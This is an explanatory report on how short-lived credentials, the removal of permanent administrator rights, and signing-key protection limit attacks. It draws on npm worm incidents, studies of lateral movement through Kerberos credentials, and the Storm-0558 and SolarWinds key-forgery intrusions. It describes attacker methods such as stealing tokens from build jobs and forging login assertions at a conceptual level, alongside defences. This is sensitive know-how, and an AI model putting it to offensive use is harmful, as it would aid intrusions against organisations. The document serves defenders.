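In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. It searched each infected machine for credentials and used the publishing tokens it found to release infected versions of more packages. A second version followed in November. GitGuardian analysed the data that the second worm took from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were build machines rather than personal computers. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760, or 11%, still worked. Some of the others may have expired, and owners may have cancelled some after the attack. Others may still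 have worked, because GitGuardian can't test every kind of secret.

GitHub had already begun to shorten the lifetimes of npm tokens. It said in *Strengthening npm security* (2025) that tokens with permission to publish, if created from mid-October, would last seven days by default, down from 30, and 90 days at most. It announced in November, in *npm security update* (2025), that developers could no longer create npm's older "classic" tokens. GitHub planned to revoke the existing ones later that month and to replace the long-lived tokens on developers' own computers with two-hour login sessions.

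GitHub also encouraged projects to use trusted publishing, which needs no stored token. The build job sends npm a short-lived token from GitHub, and npm checks that the token comes from the right project. A job can obtain temporary keys from a cloud provider in the same way.

These changes should reduce how many credentials a worm can steal. A developer who logs in once a week has a working two-hour session about 1% of the time, so a worm that searches the computer once will very likely find no usable session. The seven-day token protects much less, because a worm uses a token seconds after finding it, and a developer who always keeps a current one on the laptop is almost as exposed as before.

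There seem to be no monthly counts of hijacked packages to show whether thefts fell. GitHub also tightened its login rules, so even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to shorter credential lifetimes alone. Serious attacks continued in 2026, and two of them show what attackers used instead.

In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the main maintainer of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The project had set up trusted publishing for its current release line, but its build job also supplied an older, stored token. The security company Huntress, quoted in SecurityWeek, explained that npm uses the stored token when both are present, so the safer method had no effect. The older release line relied on a stored token. The attacker used a long-lived token to publish infected versions of both lines. According to Datadog Security Labs, npm revoked the tokens and removed the infected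 versions within about three hours, after another contributor reported the attack.

VentureBeat (2026) concludes that the reforms had left the maintainer's account as a single point of failure. The seven-day limit it gives for publishing tokens is only GitHub's default. If GitHub's rules applied to the axios token, it could have lasted up to 90 days. That is far shorter than before, but still long enough for an attack that was over in an afternoon. Datadog's table suggests that many organisations are in a similar position with their cloud keys, because they have adopted temporary credentials without removing permanent ones.

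The attack on TanStack, another group of JavaScript libraries, on May 11, 2026 was more revealing because the attackers didn't steal a stored npm token. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how they got their own code into a build job and used the job's permission to publish 84 infected versions of 42 packages in six minutes. NIST's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the US government's record of the vulnerability, confirms that they took the short-lived token from the running job and that npm accepted the new versions as coming from the real project.

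Expiry did nothing to stop this attack. Outside researchers noticed the infected versions within about 20 minutes. TanStack then marked them as unsafe, and npm's security team removed them. TanStack acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware hadn't broken some tests.

Trusted publishing probably still limited the attack. With a permanent token, the attackers could have kept publishing from any computer until somebody revoked it. Instead, they needed control of a TanStack build job, which took more work than finding a token in a file, although they only had to succeed once.

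GitHub has since added protections that don't depend on a credential's lifetime. It says that removing long-lived credentials from build systems is the most useful thing a project can do, but that no single security feature can stop these attacks. In May 2026, it introduced optional staged publishing. When a project uses it, its build job can only submit a new version, which npm holds until someone approves it with a second login factor. An attacker who controls the job can no longer release anything alone. In effect, this replaces the job's standing right to publish with approval for each release, much as Google's Tool Proxy requires approval for each sensitive command.

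GitHub has also tried to limit the damage after a bad release. Its tool for updating a project's packages now waits at least three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. People caught the axios and TanStack attacks well within that time. The delay could protect many users, since Datadog found that 60% of organisations were running some package version less than 24 hours old.

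The TanStack malware also stole credentials from companies that installed it, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the malware ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 on May 11, about a minute after the attackers began publishing it. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed were stolen, but missed one. An attacker first used that credential at 07:21 on May 14, exactly 60 hours after the theft, then copied the company's code repositories and demanded a ransom. The company refused to pay. It suspended the affected credentials on the evening of May 16, about 60 hours after that first use, and found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

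In the same attack, the attackers used a short-lived token within minutes and a longer-lived credential two and a half days later. If the second credential had been a one-hour token, it would have expired 59 hours before they tried it. But if it was a key for requesting new tokens, Grafana Labs would still have had to find and revoke it. The company froze all but critical code changes, and reopened each repository only after reviewing it and connecting it to a credential broker.

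## Does removing permanent administrator rights stop intruders from spreading?

An intruder who has taken over one machine can often log in to others with credentials that administrators have left on it. If fewer accounts hold administrator rights all the time, fewer of those credentials are worth stealing. Calculations on real networks suggest the effect can be large. In the biggest study, changes to administrators' rights and login habits cut by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could spread widely. But this study and others like it calculated how far an intruder could get, without observing any intrusions. No organisation appears to have published figures on how far real intruders spread before and after it removed permanent rights.

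### How one machine leads to the next

On a network that uses Kerberos, logging in gives the user's machine a master ticket, which it exchanges for a separate ticket for each server. An intruder who controls that machine can use the master ticket to take over every other machine on which the user has administrator rights. The intruder then collects the master tickets of anyone logged in to those machines, or waits for someone to log in, and repeats the process. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) describe this process and call it an identity snowball attack. It needs no flaw in Kerberos, because the machine is supposed to act on the user's behalf.

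Logging out doesn't always remove an administrator's credentials from a machine. *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues, 2014) explains that a Kerberos ticket expires after 10 hours by default, but that NTLM, an older Windows login method, often leaves a scrambled copy of the password on the machine until someone restarts it. An intruder can use that copy until the owner changes the password. An administrator who fixes a laptop on Monday may leave a usable credential there all week.

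Researchers draw these relationships as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. An arrow runs from a machine to each account whose credential is on that machine, and from an account to each machine where that account has administrator rights. If a chain of arrows leads from one machine to another, an intruder who takes over the first can take over the second.

Suppose the company in the earlier example has six machines: three staff laptops, the administrator's laptop, a file server and a backup server. A helpdesk account has permanent administrator rights on all four laptops, and its credential is on the three staff laptops because a technician recently logged in with it to fix them. The administrator's account has rights on the two servers, and its credential is on both of them and on the administrator's laptop.

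An intruder on any staff laptop can use the helpdesk's credential to take over the other two staff laptops and the administrator's laptop, then use the administrator's credential to take over both servers. The company now removes one permanent right, the helpdesk's right on the administrator's laptop.

| Where the intruder starts | Other machines within reach before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three staff laptops | 5 | 2 |
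| The administrator's laptop | 2 | 2 |
| Each of the two servers | 1 | 1 |
| Total over all six starting points | 19 | 10 |

An intruder on a staff laptop can no longer reach a server. How far the total falls depends heavily on which right the company removes. If it had removed the helpdesk's right on one of the staff laptops instead, the total would have fallen only to 17.

The company could also give the helpdesk the right on the administrator's laptop for an hour at a time. The arrow would then exist only during that hour, but an intruder already on a staff laptop could use it and keep control of the administrator's laptop afterwards.

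### Administrator rights in a network of 200,000 machines

Dunagan and colleagues at Microsoft drew such a graph for a large, unnamed organisation, using 8.5 days of login records from March 2007 that covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. An intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other machines from 981 of the 1,000 they picked at random.

Their software, Heat-ray, looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts. A person accepts or rejects each suggestion, depending on whether the change would stop somebody from working, and the software uses the answers to choose better suggestions in the next round. In the first round, the accepted changes removed administrator rights from 9 groups and made 69 automated scripts safer, which reduced the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. Dunagan and colleagues attribute this drop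 mainly to the group rights, because groups with thousands of members had administrator rights on some machines. After ten rounds, there were 41 dangerous starting points. Reviewing the suggestions and waiting for the software took less than three hours in total.

The scripts had been logging in to many machines with one powerful account and leaving its master ticket on each. In the safer version, the powerful account connects without exposing its master ticket, creates a temporary administrator account on the machine, runs the script with that account and then deletes the account. Changing one script this way took fewer than 20 lines of code. The method is close to just-in-time access, although the powerful account keeps its permanent rights.

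From the third round on, most changes limited where people with powerful accounts could log in, for example to their own desktop or laptop. Dunagan and colleagues also tested simpler rules, which give an idea of what each kind of change achieves alone.

| Change to the graph | Starting points, out of 1,000, that still lead to more than 1,000 machines |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Remove the administrator rights of 167 groups | About 500 |
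| Let each of the most powerful accounts log in to only one machine | About 780 |
| Both rules | About 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Removing the groups' rights roughly halved the number of machines from which an intruder could spread widely. Combining the two rules worked much better than either alone. Heat-ray did better still because it chose changes by their effect on the whole network, while the simple rules were based only on how many machines and accounts each group or account was connected to.

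Dunagan and colleagues also tested very short credential lifetimes. They assumed that every master ticket disappeared immediately after login, so an intruder could use it only if they already controlled the machine at that moment. Starting from a typical machine, the intruder could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days, because people with administrator rights kept logging in to machines the intruder already controlled, and each login supplied a new ticket. Very short credential lifetimes therefore do little to contain an intruder if accounts keep broad permanent rights.

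These results come from one organisation almost 20 years ago. The 96% reduction was calculated from an edited graph, not measured on the network after the organisation had made all the changes. The graph left out firewalls, which might have blocked some routes, and software flaws, which might have opened others.

### Why small changes can matter a lot or not at all

Connections in a network can collapse suddenly once there are few enough credentials on each machine. Hagberg and colleagues explain this with a result from graph theory. Suppose *n* computers each store the credentials of *d* users, chosen at random from *m* users. An intruder who arrives with one credential finds *d* − 1 new ones, and each of those leads to about *dn*/*m* further computers. Each computer therefore leads on average to this many more:

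d(d − 1)n/m

If the result is below 1, the intruder soon runs out of new computers, but if it is above 1, a large share of the network forms a single connected group. With 1,000 computers and 10,000 users, the result is 0.6 when each computer stores three credentials and 1.2 when it stores four.

Hagberg and colleagues tested this on nine months of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The data contained 708 million records from 11,362 users and 22,284 computers. For two ten-hour working days, each with about 10,000 computers, they calculated what would happen if the laboratory limited both the number of credentials on each computer and the number of computers holding each user's credential. On the first day, the largest connected group contained 1,476 computers with both limits set at five, and 26 with both set at three.

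Limiting only the number of credentials on each computer worked less well, because a few accounts that logged in to many computers still linked them together. The laboratory would have had to allow no more than two credentials per computer to shrink the largest group of linked computers below a tenth of its original size. Hagberg and colleagues doubt that this limit, or one on how many computers a user can be logged in to, would be practical. They treated every login as a usable link, whether or not the user had administrator rights, so an intruder would probably have reached fewer computers than their graph suggests.

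Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *D2M*, varied the number of administrators' credentials on a network. They had real login records from two Microsoft networks and Los Alamos but didn't know which credentials each machine held, so they assigned them at random. They put the most powerful credentials on one machine in 20 under loose rules, one in 50 under moderate rules and one in 80 under strict rules, with fewer lesser administrator credentials under stricter rules too. A simulated attacker then tried to reach the domain controller, the server that manages access to a Windows network.

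In a Microsoft network of 100 machines, the attacker succeeded 77% of the time under loose rules, 80% under moderate rules and never under strict ones. The last result may be largely due to the network's small size, because one in 80 machines there is a single machine. In the second Microsoft network, with 2,039 machines, the attacker succeeded less than 1% of the time under any rules, so there was little risk to remove. At Los Alamos, with 14,813 machines and many more connections between them, the success rate stayed between 97% and 98%.

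The strict rules did lengthen the attack at Los Alamos. An attacker who moved at random passed through an average of 249 machines under strict rules, compared with 45 under loose ones. Freitas and colleagues didn't include the chance of getting caught, but newer models do. In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025), for example, every step may end in detection. If each new machine brought a 1% chance of detection, an attacker would have a 64% chance of getting through 45 machines unnoticed and an 8% chance of getting through 249. Removing administrator rights may therefore help even when an attacker can still reach every machine, provided that somebody is monitoring the network.

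### Where administrators log in

In *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, Powell (2019) mapped a real Windows network of 3,791 machines. The first map included only the rights of the machines' local administrator accounts. On average, an intruder on one machine could reach 2.9 others. Powell then added the administrators who managed the wider network, using a week of login records to find which machines held their credentials. Only about a tenth of the machines did, but the average reach rose to 373.

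Most of that increase must come from the machines where those administrators had logged in, since each of their accounts typically had rights on a great many other machines. An intruder could do little from elsewhere, because only 35 of about 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach a machine where a network administrator had an open session or had left a credential. If the network administrators had held their rights only during particular tasks, the average reach would probably have been much closer to 2.9 for most of the week.

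Powell also calculated the effect of Remote Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps an administrator's credentials on their own computer when they connect to another by remote desktop. Using it everywhere would have reduced the average reach from 373 to 270. The number of machines one step away from a domain administrator's session, which gives control of the whole network, would have fallen from 149 to 94. But most of the machines it protected were servers, so an intruder who sent a malicious email to a random employee would still have had a 4% chance of landing one step away from such a session. Powell stresses that these numbers apply to one network and are meant to illustrate the method.

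### Evidence from real intrusions

Reports of individual attacks confirm that intruders use permanent rights to spread, though they can't show how often. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) describes a break-in at Microsoft that began with an old test account. The account had permanent access to an application with powerful rights, which the attackers used to create more applications and read company mailboxes. Bistolfi and colleagues are promoting a system of temporary access to data, but their argument is convincing here because a test account didn't need permanent access to anything outside the test system.

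In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues knew of no identity snowball attack inside a large company. SpecterOps (2025) describes one by Storm-0501, a group that repeatedly stole credentials and moved between machines until it had a domain administrator's rights. The group then entered the victim's cloud systems through weaknesses in the accounts that synchronised them with the domain, and later used ransomware. SpecterOps, which makes software for mapping attack routes, argues that privileged access management could not have prevented the spread, because it controls the rights a company has explicitly granted and misses routes that arise from combinations of settings.

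That is too pessimistic about administrators' rights, since a stolen domain administrator's credential is much less useful if the account has no rights between tasks. But the warning is fair for accounts that nobody thinks of as administrators, such as those that synchronise two systems. Companies also struggle to keep such routes closed. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one route to their organisation's most sensitive accounts and systems. Ngo says these routes build up gradually as administrators make configuration mistakes and log in to machines they should avoid. Ngo also cites a survey in which hired testers gained full control of up to 82% of the networks they attacked. Neither figure compares organisations that have removed permanent rights with ones that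 haven't.

Microsoft has published more about its own progress than most companies. Its Secure Future Initiative is a company-wide security programme with regular reports since 2024, but the available figures mostly count things that Microsoft has removed, installed or planned:

- TechTarget reports that Microsoft eliminated 730,000 unused applications.
- In April 2025, Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) gave a total of 6.3 million old or unused tenants removed. A tenant is a customer's or team's separate area of Microsoft's cloud.
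- Practical 365's *Practical Protection* quotes Microsoft's claim to have "significantly reduced the number of members in admin roles" in its engineering system, without a number.
- Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 5 of 28 objectives as nearing completion. By the following summer, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target and another three were nearing completion.

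Removing an unused application can close a route like the one in the Microsoft break-in, but only if the application had powerful rights. A more useful report would give the number of accounts with permanent administrator rights at the start and now, and the number of machines an intruder could reach from a typical employee's laptop. Even these figures could mislead if the company collected them on a single day. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied the permissions of programs in a large organisation's Microsoft cloud and found that some kept returning to the same states. A check on a day when a program's rights were limited would miss this pattern.

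### Routes that remain

An intruder who exploits a flaw in a server's software doesn't need anyone's rights on that server. Suppose the company with six machines has removed the helpdesk's right on the administrator's laptop, but its file server has a flaw that any laptop can exploit. An intruder on any staff laptop can now reach the file server, and from there use the administrator's credential to reach the backup server. The total in the earlier table goes back up from 10 to 16.

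A temporary right can also be too broad. One administrator's session in Powell's network gave direct access to 2,450 machines. If that administrator had received the same rights for only two hours, an intruder with suitable software could have tried all 2,450 in that time. Granting rights on one server at a time would limit the intruder to that server and any machines reachable from it.

Keeping credentials off the server doesn't fully protect an open session either. Powell notes that Windows keeps an access token in the server's memory for as long as a user is connected. An intruder who controls the server can use that token to make requests in the administrator's name, even if Remote Credential Guard is on. If an administrator with rights on many servers connects to a compromised one, all the others are at risk until the session ends.

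### Network segmentation and separate administration machines

Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts and blocking unnecessary connections between them. In the six-machine example, blocking remote logins between the four laptops would reduce the total from 19 to 4, as would removing all four of the helpdesk's permanent rights. The helpdesk would then need to connect from a separate machine that the rules allowed. Unlike temporary rights, the block would still work while the helpdesk held a grant, and it would stop some attacks on software flaws. But the company can't block connections to the file server, because staff need them to open their files, so an intruder could still exploit a flaw in the file-sharing software.

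Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, model segmentation by giving each type of connection a probability that an intruder can use it to take over the next machine. If several connections lead to the same machine, the probability that at least one works is:

W = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

For example, if a remote desktop connection would work 80% of the time and a database connection 10%, the chance that at least one works is 82%. Blocking remote desktop reduces that to 10%, while blocking the database connection reduces it only to 80%. Tyagi and Murugesan report that, in data from real companies, blocking remote desktop and SSH connections reduced the calculated spread the most. They work for ColorTokens, which sells segmentation software, and they got this result partly because they assigned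 those connections high probabilities. Blocking these connections first is still sensible, since people use them to control other machines. Tyagi and Murugesan didn't compare segmentation with removing administrator rights.

A separate administration machine is a computer that an administrator uses only for privileged work, not email or web browsing. The closest to a direct comparison is the Heat-ray test, in which restricting where powerful accounts could log in helped less than removing groups' rights, and doing both helped far more. The test probably understates the benefit of a dedicated machine, because its assumptions made the one permitted computer as easy to compromise as any other. Campus Technology reports that Microsoft had deployed 98,000 specially protected devices of this kind for access to sensitive production systems by April 2025.

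The company in the example could give its administrator a second laptop on which the helpdesk has no rights, and let the administrator's account log in to the servers only from that laptop. An intruder on a staff laptop could still take over the administrator's everyday laptop but would find no server credential on it. If the intruder got onto the second laptop some other way, they could use whatever rights the administrator held at the time, so the company would still have reason to keep those rights temporary.

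## Which permanent secrets remain, and what happens when they are stolen?

Suppose the company in the earlier example has removed its administrator's permanent rights and now issues certificates that expire after eight hours. Its certificate authority still signs every certificate with the same private key, which may be years old. Someone who copies that key can sign a certificate in the administrator's name at any time and with any expiry date, without a request, an approval or an entry in the authority's log.

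Every system of temporary credentials depends on a few lasting secrets and powers like these. Shortening the credentials' lifetimes does not limit those secrets or powers.

| What lasts | What a thief can do with it | When the thief loses it |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer's signing key | Sign credentials in any name, with any rights the servers accept | When every server stops trusting the key |
| Administrator rights over the credential broker | Issue credentials, read stored passwords or switch off approval | When the company removes the rights, but stolen passwords work until someone changes them |
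| The power to enrol devices | Register the thief's own phone or laptop as an employee's | When somebody notices the extra device and removes it |
| Account recovery | Replace an employee's password and login device | Often when the employee next fails to log in |
| The policy on who may ask | Make an account eligible for a powerful role, or tell servers to trust another issuer | When somebody notices the change and reverses it |
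| An emergency account | Skip the request process | When the company changes the password or key |

A thief can often use one permanent secret to get another. For example, a thief who enrolls a phone can approve logins for as long as it stays registered, and few people check the list of registered devices. The security company FireEye did check, and at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021), its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, agreed that an unexpected extra device for two-factor login had revealed a break-in, a couple of months after the intruders first got in. The intruders belonged to the group behind the SolarWinds campaign described below.

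### Storm-0558 and a key from 2016

In May and June 2023, an espionage group linked to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel that investigated major incidents. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to sign its own login tokens. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

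Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it still replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to that manual process. It had no automatic alert to warn staff about the age of active keys.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second mistake meant it gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart.

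Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally named a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, as the most likely source. Microsoft corrected this in March 2024 because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It still suspected that operational errors had let the key leave its protected environment, and that the group had reached the key through an engineer's account.

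The group controlled that account from April to August 2021, after the key was due to be retired. If Microsoft's suspicion is right, retiring the key on time would have left the group with one that no longer worked. The group might then have looked for a newer key, but regular replacement would have limited how long that one worked too. The Cyber Safety Review Board concludes that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys, automated the process or set up alerts for old ones.

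The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a detailed log that Microsoft sold as part of a more expensive licence. Few if any other victims had bought that licence. The group had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks by the time Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24. The group almost immediately began sending phishing emails to regain access, which suggests that it had no second working key.

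### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds's network-management product. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the White House had counted nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies among those affected.

Orion often held broad permanent privileges on its customers' networks. In some of those networks, the intruders gained administrator rights and stole the key that the organisation's login server uses to sign SAML assertions, the statements that tell cloud services who has logged in. Microsoft (2020) explained that the intruders could then impersonate any existing user, including highly privileged ones. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes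 the results as "unauthorized but valid tokens". The cloud services accepted them without checking with the login server that it had issued them.

CISA also cites the security company Volexity's finding that the group had stolen a secret key from a two-factor login system. The intruders could use the key to generate a cookie that bypassed the second factor.

The intruders mostly used methods other than forged logins. NDTV reports that Smith testified that forged logins harmed only about 15% of the campaign's victims, and that the intruders needed access to a victim's systems before they could forge anything. Smith had some reason to play the technique down, since it often gave access to Microsoft's cloud. But it was hardly a surprise, because attackers had used it since at least 2017, according to a US government warning that Schneier quotes in *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds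 Breach)*.

CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* reports that these intruders used forged logins to add their own credentials to existing cloud applications. Replacing the signing key was not enough to remove them, because those credentials would have kept working. An intruder who controlled the login system could also leave the key alone and add a second login server to the list of trusted ones.

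Just-in-time access would have made some of these forgeries less effective, because a thief who forged an administrator's login would still have had to request the role. But a thief with the signing key can also forge the approver's login and approve the request. A second person's approval protects against this only if the approver proves their identity in a way that doesn't depend on the same issuer.

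In the NIST draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) describe one such method. The user registers a hardware security key directly with the sensitive service, which checks the key separately after accepting the login statement. They consider this too inconvenient for most uses but reasonable for a few high-risk systems.

### Break-ins through the access tool

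According to Uber's *Security update*, the attacker who breached the company in 2022 probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web, then sent login requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions to a number of tools. The attacker said the decisive find was a script on a shared drive that contained an administrator's password for Uber's access-management system. That system stored passwords for many other systems, so one permanent password in a file exposed them all.

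BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control users' computers remotely. In December 2024, the company found that intruders had a key to the cloud version. They had used it to reset passwords and reach workstations at the US Treasury, where they opened unclassified documents. BeyondTrust revoked the key, but the Treasury could not have replaced it regularly itself, because the key belonged to BeyondTrust.

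An attacker may not need a credential if the access tool has a flaw. In August 2025, the security company Cyata disclosed 14 flaws in HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur, two products that store secrets for programs. An outsider could have combined several of them to run code on a Conjur server without logging in. In February 2026, BeyondTrust fixed a flaw that let outsiders run commands on its remote-support and privileged-access servers without logging in. Attackers were exploiting it within days.

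A thief who breaks into a server that stores 5,000 permanent passwords can copy them all at once, and the company then has to change every one. A broker that creates one-hour credentials on request has far less to copy. The thief can issue new credentials while in control of the broker, but the last of them expires an hour after the company shuts the thief out. The broker loses this advantage if it keeps its signing key in an ordinary file, because the thief can copy the key and use it to create credentials after being shut out.

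### Keeping the signing key in hardware

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and signs data without releasing the keys. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require one for signing keys in the US government's highest-risk systems. For moderate-risk systems, they would also allow a server's own security chip or an isolated area of its memory. These options can be faster or cheaper but expose more to attack. They would permit software storage only for low-risk systems.

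If Microsoft's key did leave its protected environment through an operational error, keeping it in a device that never releases keys would have prevented the theft. An intruder who controls the issuer can still use the device to forge credentials, just as one who controls a laptop can use its security chip. But the intruder can forge them only while inside the issuer, and each signature can leave a record.

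Hardware also complicates recovery. If the only copy of a key is in one device and the device fails, nobody can get a new credential. A company therefore needs a second device or a backup, and the backup needs the same protection as the original. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that at least two people take part whenever staff handle keys manually.

### Replacing it automatically

The same draft recommends a maximum period of use for each signing key, based on how many organisations depend on the key. The last column uses the earlier rule that a credential stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left.

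| Where the issuer uses the key | Longest recommended use | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Across many customers of a cloud provider | 30 days | 15 days |
| For one customer of a cloud provider | 3 months | About 45 days |
| In an organisation's own login system | 1 year | 6 months |

These limits are far shorter than the seven years that Microsoft's key worked, but 15 days is still long enough to copy a mailbox. Replacing secrets is most useful against old copies in backups, crash dumps and forgotten folders.

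The main danger of replacing keys is an outage like Microsoft's. Every server must receive the new public key before the issuer switches to the new key, or the server will reject valid credentials. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise organisations to automate the change and have servers accept both keys for a while, though the overlap gives a thief that much longer to use the old key. Not all software makes automation easy. Łaskawiec (2026), in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, compared the draft with Keycloak, an open-source login server, and found that automatic replacement of signing keys was still on its list of future work.

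### Separate issuers for separate systems

If a company uses one certificate authority for its file servers and another for its payment systems, a thief who steals the file-server authority's key can't forge certificates for the payment systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that Oracle's cloud gives each customer its own key pair. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would limit each key to the smallest reasonable group, and bar a provider's commercial keys from working in its government systems.

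Separate signing keys limit the damage from a theft only if the servers enforce the separation. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but Storm-0558 got into business accounts with a consumer key because some software accepted either. A company can test the separation by signing a credential with the wrong key and checking that every server refuses it.

Each additional issuer also needs its own hardware, replacement schedule, logs and emergency plan, so a small security team that can protect two issuers well may protect ten badly.

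### Spotting credentials the issuer never issued

A forged credential has a valid signature, but the issuer has no record of it. CISA recommends searching for logins to cloud services that have no matching event on the organisation's own login server. Okta's *SAML Certificate Security* (2020) gives customers similar advice. The company in the example could run a similar check every night by comparing the certificates its file servers accepted with those its authority signed.

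Some forged login statements also have unusual timing. CISA says that most organisations' login statements are valid for an hour, so one that lasts 24 hours is suspicious, as is one used at the exact moment it was issued. A careful forger can copy normal values, so comparing the two sets of records is more reliable.

The comparison requires complete logs from both sides. CISA warns that Microsoft's standard licences kept records for only 90 days, and its more expensive ones for a year. The SolarWinds campaign ran from about March to December 2020, so an organisation that had a standard licence and began looking in December could have checked only the last third of it. An intruder who controls the issuer may also add false entries to its log, so the company should keep a copy that the issuer's administrators can't change.

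A service can stop the first theft only by checking each credential with the issuer before accepting it, because comparing records afterwards is too late. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google has rebuilt its identity system to work this way as far as possible, recording each credential in a database when it issues it. But a service can then no longer check a credential alone, so a database failure can lock everyone out.

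Neither kind of check catches an intruder who gets the real issuer to sign a false credential, because the issuer then has a record of it. Hardware and record-matching work best together. The hardware forces the intruder to go through the issuer, where the company can look for credentials that match no approved request. If the intruder copies the key anyway, record-matching catches them.

A cancelled key can also help expose intruders. After Microsoft stopped using the 2016 key, any new signature made with it had to come from the intruders, which helped Microsoft trace them.

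### Emergency accounts

An emergency account has to work when the issuer doesn't, so its credential can't come from the issuer or expire after an hour. The account is a standing privilege that the company keeps on purpose. Companies usually protect the credential by sealing it, splitting it and sounding an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

Sealing can mean putting a long random password or a hardware key in a tamper-evident envelope in a safe. Malware cannot copy it from there, and a broken seal shows that somebody has opened the envelope. However, an engineer may have to travel to the safe during an outage.

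Splitting the secret prevents one person from using the account alone. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder learns nothing about the secret, but any two holders can draw the line and read off the secret. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of holders needed to three or more.

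Suppose five people hold shares and any three can recover the password. If each person has a 90% chance of being reachable at night, at least three will be reachable 99.1% of the time. Requiring all five would lower that to 59%. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each share, the chance of getting three or more is about 0.12%. These figures assume that the five are independent, which isn't true if they all keep their shares on the same kind of laptop, or if the outage has also cut off their phones.

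An alarm on any use of the account is unusually reliable because nobody should use the account on an ordinary day. The alarm must reach people by a route that doesn't depend on the failed system. After each use or test, the company should change the password and issue new shares, since the people who combined the old shares have seen the password.

### One guarded key or thousands

Critics can argue that temporary credentials make the worst case worse, because they replace many keys that each open one server with an issuer's key that opens them all. In the NDTV article, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the SolarWinds forgeries raised a similar concern about cloud companies. Herr suggests that these companies may not have done enough about unlikely but very high-impact failures in the systems on which the rest of their security depends.

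A company can guard one key much better than thousands. Suppose it has 1,000 servers, each with its own permanent key, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The company should expect to lose ten servers a year. If it replaces those keys with one issuer whose key also has a 1% chance of theft, the expected loss is still ten servers a year, but the company loses all 1,000 at once, about once a century. If hardware and monitoring reduce the issuer's chance of theft to 0.1% a year, the expected loss falls to one server a year.

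The better arrangement also depends on what the thief wants. If each of the 1,000 servers holds a copy of the files the thief wants, separate keys are a very poor defence, because the chance of at least one being stolen within a year is over 99.99%. If the company could survive losing ten servers but not all of them, a single issuer is acceptable only if its key is much safer than an ordinary one. Dividing the servers among ten issuers would limit any one theft to 100 servers, provided the company can guard ten keys as well as one.

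The case for a single issuer therefore depends on the company guarding the key, and Storm-0558 shows that even a very large company may fail to. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft lacked controls that other big cloud providers had, so the breach doesn't show that those controls don't work. Most companies already have a login system with a signing key. If they issue temporary credentials through that system, they add little new concentration of risk and can remove thousands of permanent keys. Each extra broker with its own permanent key adds another secret to guard and replace.

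## What do AI labs and security standards say about access to model weights?

After someone copies a model's weights, the developer cannot disable the copy the way a company can stop trusting a stolen signing key or change stolen passwords. The thief can run the copy on other computers without contacting the developer or presenting a credential, so expiring or revoking credentials has no effect on it.

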